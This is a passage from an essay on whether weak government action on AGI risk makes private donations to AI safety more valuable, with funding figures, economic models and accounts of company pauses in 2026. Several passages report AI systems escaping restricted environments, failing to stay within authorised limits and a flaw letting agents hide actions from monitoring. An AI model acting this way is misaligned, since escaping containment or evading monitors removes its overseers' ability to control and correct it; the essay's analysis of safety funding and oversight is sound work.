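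The factor of eleven depends on how quickly returns diminish as spending grows. It is only about 3.3 if the good done grows with the square root of spending. If returns don't diminish at all, the next dollar does the same good whether or not the government spends anything.

The world is still worse off without the government's $2 billion, which would have multiplied total spending by eleven, or about three and a half doublings. Private donors who double their own spending make up for only one of those doublings.

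The calculation also assumes that k is the same in both cases. But a government may spend little because its scientists looked at the problem and found nothing worth funding. Low spending would then suggest that little can be done. Knowing why governments spend so little on rare catastrophes in general would help us judge whether this explains the neglect of AGI risk.

### What governments should spend by their own standards

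In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade. That would give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

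They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, the benefits are as follows:

1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an event that kills five billion gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
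2. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Official cost-benefit analysis gives later benefits less weight. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package easily passes the test. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is a better estimate. With that estimate, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

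These figures exclude benefits to foreigners, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. A government would therefore have good reason to pay even if it cared nothing for other countries or distant generations. So countries' wish to leave the cost to one another doesn't fully explain why they spend so little.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The pandemic measures have firmer support because pandemics, unlike AI catastrophes, have a historical record. Pandemics about as bad as COVID-19 happen roughly once a century, and the measures would be worth their cost if they prevented a fifth of them.

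AI is also a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion. On the same cautious values, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or roughly 0.016% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The spending would have to remove about a tenth of that decade's risk, so even a sceptical government should pay for it if somebody has projects that can achieve this.

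In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction by AI, even if the risk were low. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. This supports much higher total spending, but it does not show what a donor's next project would achieve.

### Why experience does not correct the mistake

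In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that societies misjudge rare catastrophes and handle them badly because they have little or no experience of them. This differs from the "tragedy of the commons", in which, for example, each fishing boat takes a little too much until the fish run out. In that case, people can see stocks falling and learn from experience to agree on limits.

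Wiener gives several reasons why governments may leave this work undone. People find it hard to imagine an event they have never seen, and they don't feel a million deaths as a million times worse than one. The law is also a poor deterrent to global disasters, because a company that caused one could never pay for the damage, and the courts may not survive to hold it liable.

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener thinks it worries less than they do about rare catastrophes. If so, a politician who follows the voters will spend too little on these risks, even if the government's own scientists are alarmed.

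The scientists may also have trouble convincing anyone. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, models several parties who contribute to a shared harm and receive advice they cannot check from an expert who cares about everyone's welfare. Each party bears only part of the damage, so it would cut back less than the expert wants, which gives the expert a reason to exaggerate. The parties know this, so when there are many of them, or the damage is not severe, they ignore the expert and act on what they already believed. This may be one reason the break-in at Hugging Face moved governments more than years of warnings had, since officials could see for themselves that it had happened.

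None of these explanations implies that there is no useful work to do, so low government spending is weak evidence that little can be done. But AGI is a harder case than pandemics, because vaccines have worked before and nobody has shown that any method can keep AGI under control.

### Whether private donors fill the gap

The factor of eleven depends on donors giving $0.2 billion whatever the government does, which economists have reasons to doubt. In 1983 Peter Warr showed that moving income between people who pay for a public good need not change how much they provide in total. The same reasoning applies when a government taxes donors to pay for work they already support.

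Suppose a woman with $100,000 gives $10,000 to safety research. The government then taxes her $1,000 and spends it on the same research. If she cuts her gift to $9,000, she still keeps $90,000 and the research still gets $10,000. She preferred that outcome when she first chose, so she will choose it again. Each dollar of tax then crowds out a dollar of giving, and total funding for the research stays the same.

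Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that this result holds only if the government taxes people who already give, and takes no more from each than they would have given. Most taxpayers give nothing to AGI work, so a $2 billion programme would raise total spending. Even if every donor stopped giving, spending would be $2 billion instead of $2.2 billion, and the factor would be ten instead of eleven.

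James Andreoni added that people also enjoy the act of giving, which he called a "warm glow". Paying tax does not give them that feeling, so we would expect donors to cut their gifts by less than the tax they pay.

Studies of real charities have found everything from almost no crowding out to a lot of it. In 1989, Bruce Kingma estimated that an extra dollar of government support for American public radio stations reduced listeners' gifts by about 13 cents. In 2011, Andreoni and Abigail Payne found a fall of about 75 cents across a large group of American charities, mostly because charities that received grants put less effort into raising money. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of many studies in 2017 and found that an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in laboratory experiments but increased them by an average of 6 cents in studies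 of actual giving. People in a laboratory know exactly what the government has given, while many ordinary donors probably never notice.

If government funding leads donors to give less, they may give more when a government fails to fund the work. The work would then be less neglected than the premise implies. The table shows what happens in the earlier example if donors replace part of the government's missing $2 billion.

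| Share of the missing money that donors replace | Private spending | Value of the next dollar compared with its value under a competent government |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2 billion | 11 times |
| 25% | $0.7 billion | 3.1 times |
| 64% | $1.5 billion | 1.5 times |
| All | $2.2 billion | The same |

A few large foundations provide most of the private money for AI safety, and their staff follow government policy closely. They are likely to respond to it more than radio listeners do, so the lower rows are more plausible here than for an ordinary charity.

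### How much the field received in 2025 and 2026

Private funding has grown well past the $0.2 billion in the example. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice, because one funder may give to another. The figures for 2026 also include plans and guesses. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, for example, comes from a hiring page that the organisation later took down. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another $250 million, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants.

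Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. So the growth came mostly from donors who were already convinced.

The main government bodies that test advanced models have much less. DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times reported. Spread over the same four years, that would raise its yearly budget by half.

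The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks for more funding, Congress allocated $55 million to NIST's AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11 million and report that the administration requested $28 million for 2027.

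| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders (Manifund) | About $0.57 billion | About $1.85 billion expected | Grants for AI safety, some counted twice, and some of Coefficient Giving's grants on other catastrophic risks |
| UK AI Security Institute (DSIT) | £66 million | £60 million, before the October increase | The institute's budget for the year starting in April |
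| US CAISI (Gates and Szakal) | – | $11 million | Testing and standards, for the fiscal year starting in October 2025 |
| AI companies' own safety research | Not published | Not published | – |

The two government rows leave out research grants from other agencies, so they understate what the two governments spend. Still, philanthropists expected to give about twenty times as much in 2026 as these two bodies had in their budgets.

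AI companies' own safety research could be the largest item. In a model, Li Gan assumes that a leading company uses 5% of its computing power for safety. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing would put $500 million into safety, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's list gave in 2025. But a company might count as safety work that mainly makes its chatbot more obedient or harder to misuse, which may do little to control AGI.

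### Whether the field is still neglected

At the level of giving expected in 2026, another $2 billion from a competent government would roughly double the total. The next private dollar would do about 2.1 times as much good without that government money as with it, instead of eleven times. Counting companies' useful research lowers the factor further. Government failure is therefore a much weaker reason to give money to AGI work than it was when the field was small.

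Whether the field is neglected also depends on what its funding is compared with. Philanthropists alone expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, the yearly average of Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over a decade. But that is still small next to spending on making AI more capable and widely used. Even in Britain, which has one of the best-funded safety bodies, the main research funder, UKRI, says it committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. The AI Security Institute was to receive £240 million over the same period, before the October increase.

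Charities still do some jobs that a competent state would do. In aviation, a public agency investigates serious accidents, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI itself brought in two main outside groups. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that one of them was Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, which is about three times CAISI's budget per year.

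Inspections between leading AI companies are another example. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer Jaan Tallinn finances, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting them, according to Manifund. The inspectors would look for risks such as AI systems escaping from tests before release. A state could require these inspections by law, while the fund can only pay companies to agree to them. Government has therefore left useful work undone, but the work costs a donor more than it would cost a government.

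### When governments spend badly or well

The example compares a competent government with one that spends nothing, but a bad government may spend a lot on the wrong things. If it spends $2 billion and only a tenth goes to useful safety work, total useful spending, including private money, is $0.4 billion, and the next private dollar does 5.5 times as much good as it would under the competent government. This is still a reason to give. But if the other $1.8 billion speeds up AGI, or hires safety researchers to do something less useful, donors have to do more just to keep the risk where it was.

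American budgets can mix the two aims. The proposed increase for CAISI would pay for tests of cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but Gates and Szakal list faster AI innovation and American "marketplace dominance" among its purposes. The same 2027 budget proposal would cut about $707 million from the main civilian agency for cyberdefence while increasing AI research, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). A total for "government spending on AI" would hide both the mixed purposes and the cyberdefence cut.

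Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a package of about £600 million, the largest part of which goes to biosecurity. Protection against pathogens is useful, particularly if AI helps people make them, but it would do little to stop an AGI that its developers could not control.

That package also shows how a good government can draw in private effort, since donors did not simply withdraw because the state was paying. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though these are worth less than the same amount in cash because credits cost a company less than their listed price. The AI Security Institute runs a separate fund of more than £27 million for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), and its backers include charities and AI companies.

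A government can also make each private dollar more useful, for example by giving independent researchers access to models before release. If this help made private work five times as effective in the original example, the next private dollar would be only 2.2 times as valuable without the government as with it. If the help made private work more than eleven times as effective, the dollar would do more good with a competent government, and the argument from neglect would reverse.

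### When people are scarcer than money

The field may be shorter of grantmakers than of money. Luke Muehlhauser, who now makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money was held up because very few people could find and check good projects. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If his team hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

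One commenter, who has assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and did not see why funding them required a rare expert. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, and that his team lacked time to reassess others. His last reason, an example of diminishing returns, was that some could do good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet his team's standard.

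In an invented example, 2,000 people have the skills to do useful work and each needs $300,000 a year for pay and computing, so the field can use $600 million a year. If donors already offer more than that, another million dollars achieves nothing for now, while another skilled person would put $300,000 of the unspent money to use. A government that offered $2 billion without training anybody would also add nothing, and no work would go undone without it, but it would add a great deal by paying for thousands of doctorates in AI safety.

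Donors can reduce the shortage of skilled people, though slowly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. Coefficient Giving has started a programme to find founders for new organisations, because it sees more promising projects than people to run them. If AGI is decades away, such spending can remove most of the shortage. If it is two or three years away, many of the people who could help already have other jobs, and a good engineer or official who changes career may help more than another large donation.

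## Whether direct work can succeed without competent governments

Even a field with enough money and people can fail if nobody uses what it produces. Expecting governments to handle AGI badly is a reason to put more effort into direct risk work if that work can make up for their failure, but a reason to put in less if it needs governments to put it into practice. Each condition holds for some kinds of work, so a pessimist about governments has to ask which kinds matter most.

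### Substitutes and complements

Two efforts are *substitutes* if either can secure the result alone. Sprinklers and a fire brigade can each put out a small fire, so sprinklers help most where the brigade is slow. Two efforts are *complements* if the result requires both. A vaccine does little good without clinics to give it, so a better vaccine helps least in a country with few clinics.

A simple model applies this to AGI. The model is an original one and its numbers are invented. Let g be the chance that governments act adequately, and d the chance that direct work yields adequate safety methods, and suppose that the two are independent. If either is enough, catastrophe happens only when both fail:

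survival = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − d)

Raising d by one percentage point then raises the chance of survival by 1 − g points, because the extra success makes a difference only where governments would have failed. If survival takes both, then

survival = g × d

and an extra point of d is worth g points, because it makes a difference only where governments do their part.

Nobody knows which formula is right, so let w be the share of scenarios in which either effort is enough. On average,

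value of an extra point of d = w(1 − g) + (1 − w)g

| Share of scenarios in which either is enough (w) | Weak governments (g = 0.2) | Better governments (g = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Worse government raises the value of direct work when w is above one half and lowers it when w is below one half. At one half, the chance of survival is the average of g and d, so an extra point of d raises that chance by half a point regardless of g.

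The differences in the table are fairly small. Weak governments make extra direct work about a third more valuable in the first row and about 30% less valuable in the second. The lack of government funding could easily matter more. If a competent government would have added $2 billion to the philanthropic money expected in 2026, the lack of that funding roughly doubles what the next private dollar achieves. Weak government then makes that dollar more valuable on balance unless w is below about one eighth. But if AI companies also did $5 billion of useful safety research a year, the lack of government funding would raise the effect of the next dollar by only about 30%, and the threshold for w would be about 0.35.

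The model leaves out partial success, such as governments passing half the rules that safety requires or researchers finding a method that usually works. It also counts points of d without accounting for the effort each one takes, which is large on a logistic success curve when success is unlikely.

Some scenarios fit neither formula. If the world needs only a cheap safety method, and governments can't find one themselves, an extra point of d is worth a full point however competent governments are. If only a worldwide ban would help, a better safety method is worth nothing. The more likely these scenarios are, the less the quality of government affects the value of direct work.

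The variables g and d are also not independent, because officials can require a safety method more easily once somebody has shown that it works. Suppose governments have a 40% chance of acting adequately if direct work succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails. With w at 0.3, an extra point of d is then worth 0.52 points, compared with 0.38 if the chance were 20% in both cases. A promising method could also lower g, by reassuring officials so much that they put off laws they should have passed.

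### Best shots and weakest links

Economists have a related way of sorting public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's contributions to these goods do not always add up. Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into a shared project. Under the usual *summation* rule, everyone gets 16 units of benefit. Under a *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets 2, because the smallest contribution limits the benefit. Under a *best-shot* rule, everyone gets 9, because only the largest contribution counts.

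In the AGI model, scenarios where either effort is enough for survival follow a best-shot rule, and scenarios where survival requires both follow a weakest-link rule. Setting w to one half gives the same result as a summation rule.

The rule also affects how much people contribute. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less than usual under the weakest-link rule and by more than usual under the best-shot rule. Someone who skimps under the weakest-link rule lowers the result for everybody, including themselves, whereas under the best-shot rule people are tempted to wait for somebody else's attempt. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in laboratory experiments (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

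In Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, the economist Scott Barrett gave the example of an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful mission would save everyone, and Barrett was confident that somebody would pay for it because it would be worth the cost to a single country acting alone.

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, the kind where one incompetent government can undo the work of all the others. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and the virus might have survived if health workers had not isolated that person and vaccinated the people around them. Somalia's government could help at the time, but it fell in 1991. Barrett thought the world probably could not have eradicated smallpox in the years that followed.

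The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to AI, assuming that governments would lead its development. It classed the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI as a best-shot problem like asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a serious attempt at it if they were not racing each other. It put avoiding the race in a different category, *mutual restraint*, in which countries provide the good by not doing something, as in Barrett's example of nuclear non-proliferation.

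Mutual restraint is harder to achieve than cooperation under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. Under that rule, a country gains nothing by leaving its own link weak, but in James Miller's race, a country that breaks an agreement to go slowly may win.

One team can discover a safety method, but the method protects the world only if everyone who builds dangerous systems uses it. Suppose five leading companies each have an independent 90% chance of using the method. The chance that all five use it is only 59%. If the method is so useful and places so little burden on companies that each has a 99% chance of using it, the chance rises to 95%. Whether a method can succeed without governments therefore depends largely on how much it burdens its users.

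### Who has to act for each kind of work

| Kind of work | Who must act | Relation to competent government |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap safety methods | Researchers, then companies in their own interest | Mostly a substitute |
| Costly methods that slow a company down | Every leading company, under rules that bind them all | A complement |
| Evaluations | Testers, companies that let them in, and someone who can stop a dangerous model | Mixed |
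| Information security | Each company, with help from the state against foreign spies | A substitute against criminals, a complement against states |
| Treaty design | Governments, above all the United States and China | A complement |

Paul Christiano's point that safety work can pay for itself applies most clearly to cheap methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives another reason for companies to adopt them. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that, almost without fail, those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It doesn't depend on governments, but Amodei admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

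The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a poor trade, since he thinks even Anthropic's own standards fall far short of what safety requires.

Methods that slow a company down are different because a company that uses them alone falls behind. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next one, so that AI systems don't build their own successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic itself has promised to try a 14-day wait. Amodei calls this an experiment, so the company may later extend it, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a leading company will wait if its rivals must wait too.

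Evaluations can partly succeed without a government. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review depended on OpenAI to give the testers access and to act on what they found.

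OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could settle how much evaluators may see. It could also give someone the power, which no charity has, to block a model that fails its tests.

AI companies have a strong interest in stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anthropic has moved sensitive training to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But if several companies have similar models, a thief can steal from the one with the weakest security. Foreign intelligence services are even harder to stop. *Responsible scaling policy v3*,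 an account of Anthropic's safety policy, cites a RAND report for the claim that strong protection against state-backed attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies.

Treaty design is the kind of direct work that depends most on governments. Barrett argued that a climate treaty must attract wide participation, give countries a reason to comply, and require large enough cuts. He thought the 1997 Kyoto Protocol failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, China did not have to reduce its emissions, and Canada exceeded its limit by more than 30%. A researcher can draft an AGI treaty that avoids these faults, but it lowers the risk only if states adopt it.

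Such a draft may still be useful when g is low, because governments sometimes change their minds quickly. For example, an already written definition of an AI incident might have helped the United States and China in their hurried talks of September 2026. AI Impacts also saw some hope in unwritten rules. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage, and states that understood the danger of superhuman AI might develop a similar taboo.

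### Whether companies will restrain themselves

If AI companies would slow down voluntarily when their systems became dangerous, even costly methods could succeed without competent governments. In 2026 they did so several times. In late September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet without permission. It resumed on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixing the flaws they found. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

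Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays".

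No law required any of this, so it is good evidence that leading companies will sometimes give up money or time for safety, at least when the danger is visible and the delay is short.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay meant much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also released new versions of two leading models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company did postpone something, because its prospectus told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

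Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei's announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. The rise could mean investors tolerate caution, or that they thought a six-week delay would do Anthropic little harm.

The delay may also have had little effect on the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Li Gan used. The group estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues meanwhile. Lifland thinks the delay is slightly longer.

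Waiting periods look more useful in the same model. The next table gives the group's median estimates of how long each one would delay two milestones if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait before a new model may help improve the next | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
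| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, even a company that kept all its promises would provide only a small part of the time needed.

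### Competition and the end of a pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with more flexible ones. Its main reason was that the risk depends on every leading developer, so a company that slows down alone may fall behind without making the world safer.

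Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) accordingly has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It separates what the company will do alone from what the company thinks everyone must do together, which is roughly the distinction between substitutes and complements.

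People dispute how much Anthropic gave up. Readers of a forum post also titled *Responsible scaling policy v3* disagreed about whether such policies had ever meant that a company would pause even if its rivals did not. One reader thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as making an exception for when rivals did not pause.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its training anyway, which shows that a company can restrain itself without having promised to. The pledge still has value, because a pledge is most useful when a company has strong reasons to break it. Anthropic delayed when it was among the leaders and had just raised a great deal of money. A company that had fallen behind or was running out of cash would find the same decision much harder.

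Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. He argues that a single company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He therefore asks for laws that bind every leading developer. He also considers a complete pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

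In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when its head called for everyone to slow down. A leading company may well gain from a rule that stops others from catching up. That is a reason for someone else to write the rule, but it gives no reason to expect that companies can do without one.

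### What scientists and companies did in the past

Jia Yuan Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for past cases in which scientists or companies limited a dangerous technology with little government involvement. He listed 20 candidates, spent an hour or two on each, and found six that were similar enough to AI development and well enough documented to study.

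Scientists' two most successful attempts to restrict their own research were in nuclear physics and genetics. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear research that might help Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement on carbon, and the American National Academy of Sciences later arranged with scientific journals to hold back sensitive papers. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, after some of them had called for a temporary halt to the work.

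Loke found five conditions that seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- People could see the risk clearly.
- The government looked likely to step in if nobody else acted.
- The field was small.
- Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort.
- Respected scientists backed it.

The most successful cases had nearly all of these. An effort in nanotechnology, where the danger was less obvious, failed, and so did one in synthetic biology, which had no gatekeepers. But companies that make synthetic DNA agreed to screen their orders and customers, under pressure from large drug companies that bought from them. Four firms controlled 80% of the synthetic DNA market.

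AI in 2026 met some of these conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face made the risk visible, and only a few companies build the most capable models. But an AI company that stops for a year might lose its business to a rival, whereas Szilard asked physicists only to delay publication, and the biologists at Asilomar accepted limits on only some experiments. Journals and customers also can't easily keep an AI company out of the market.

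The second condition is the most awkward for anyone who hopes companies will make up for weak governments. The Asilomar scientists acted largely to avoid rules written by outsiders, and fear of regulation seems to have motivated the DNA companies too. If the threat of regulation makes companies restrain themselves, they will do so less when nobody expects the government to act. Company action would then depend partly on competent government, even when no official is involved.

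That may also explain some of what happened in 2026. American legislation on AI had largely stalled, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders had called for new rules, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic announced its delay at the end of November. Amodei's concern may be sincere, but a company that expects new rules has good reason to show restraint early. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what companies would do under a government that did not threaten to regulate them.

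Governments usually took over the private rules later. The American government wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, and the National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of funding. The synthetic DNA industry is a partial exception, because the official guidance that followed was weaker than the companies' own standards. Loke warns against reading too much into six cases, many of them from biology, and is wary of drawing causal conclusions. Even so, the cases suggest that private rules work best as a first version of public ones, so a researcher who writes a good voluntary standard may be doing some of a future government's work.

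### How often direct work could be enough

The value of w depends more on how hard AGI is to control than on governments. Someone who shares Holden Karnofsky's hope that ordinary commercial safety work will be enough at first might set w at 0.7. Lifland's view that safety will take many years of slower development implies a w of perhaps 0.3 or less, because no single researcher or company can make rivals wait that long.

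People who think AGI is very hard to control and expect governments to fail have the weakest reason to fund safety methods that depend on a general slowdown. A donor who gives equal weight to 0.7 and 0.3 has an average w of 0.5. For her, an extra point of d is worth half a point however competent governments are. Learning that governments are weak therefore gives her no reason to do more or less direct work, except insofar as it changes how neglected that work is.

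Expecting governments to do badly is a reason to choose different work, though. If g is 0.2, an extra point of d is worth 0.8 points where companies will adopt the method unprompted, but only 0.2 where governments must impose it. A project that relies on governments therefore has to raise d four times as much for the same money to be equally good. If g is 0.6, the project that relies on governments is the better choice, because its extra point of d is worth 0.6 points and the other project's is worth only 0.4.

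A company that would gladly adopt a cheap method may also be willing to pay to invent it, so a donor could spend a million dollars on something the company would have developed a few months later. The best opportunities are probably methods that are cheap to use but unprofitable to invent, for example because every rival could copy them once they were published. Each company would then rather wait for another to do the research, which is the problem Hirshleifer described with best-shot public goods. A donor can pay for that research without any government action.

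## How AGI work compares with other causes when governments are weak

A donor who expects governments to fail at AGI still has to decide whether AGI work is the best use of her money. That depends on a ratio:

priority of AGI work = (value of the next dollar spent on AGI risk) ÷ (value of the next dollar spent on the best alternative)

To choose between AGI work and another cause, a donor can divide the good that extra money would do in AGI work by the good it would do in the other cause, and should fund AGI work if the ratio is above 1. Weak governments can change both values, so AGI work can become more valuable and still fall in priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra $1 million saves 240 lives in expectation through AGI work and 200 through global health, a ratio of 1.2. If weak governments double both figures, the ratio stays the same. But if they raise the AGI figure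 by 30% and double the global health figure, AGI work saves 312 lives and global health saves 400. The ratio falls to 0.78, so the donor should switch to global health even though AGI work does more good than before.

### Correlated incompetence

A government that handles one problem badly often handles others badly too, because they all depend on the same legislature, civil service and public trust. In the COVID-19 studies, general government effectiveness predicted deaths better than the overall preparedness index did. A donor who learns that an AI law has failed should therefore be a little more pessimistic about pandemics and foreign aid too.

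She might think there is a 70% chance that the failure reflects general government weakness, in which case the next dollar becomes 30% more valuable in both AGI work and global health. Otherwise the problem is particular to AI, and the next dollar becomes 30% more valuable only in AGI work. AGI work therefore gains 30% either way and global health gains 21% on average, so the value of AGI work relative to global health rises by only about 7%.

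The contrast between binding American chip controls and voluntary safety promises suggests that some of the pessimism about how governments will handle AGI is particular to AGI. Malaria control also has no close equivalent to the race between the United States and China that James Miller describes, because no country gains by leaving its neighbours sick.

The causes also depend on different governments. The US and Chinese governments matter most for AGI, while a malaria charity needs the health ministry of Malawi or Nigeria to cooperate. The same government's failures can strengthen the case for donating to one cause and weaken it for another. When the United States cuts its aid budget, private donors can fund some of the cheap life-saving work it drops, but they may be able to do little to replace an arms control treaty that it lets expire.

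### How five other causes depend on governments

**Global health** charities can do a lot under weak governments. A charity that hands out bed nets needs permission and usually some help from local health workers, but not a new law or a treaty. Governments in rich countries have also left these charities more to do by cutting aid. In July 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which had managed more than $40 billion in 2023. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027.

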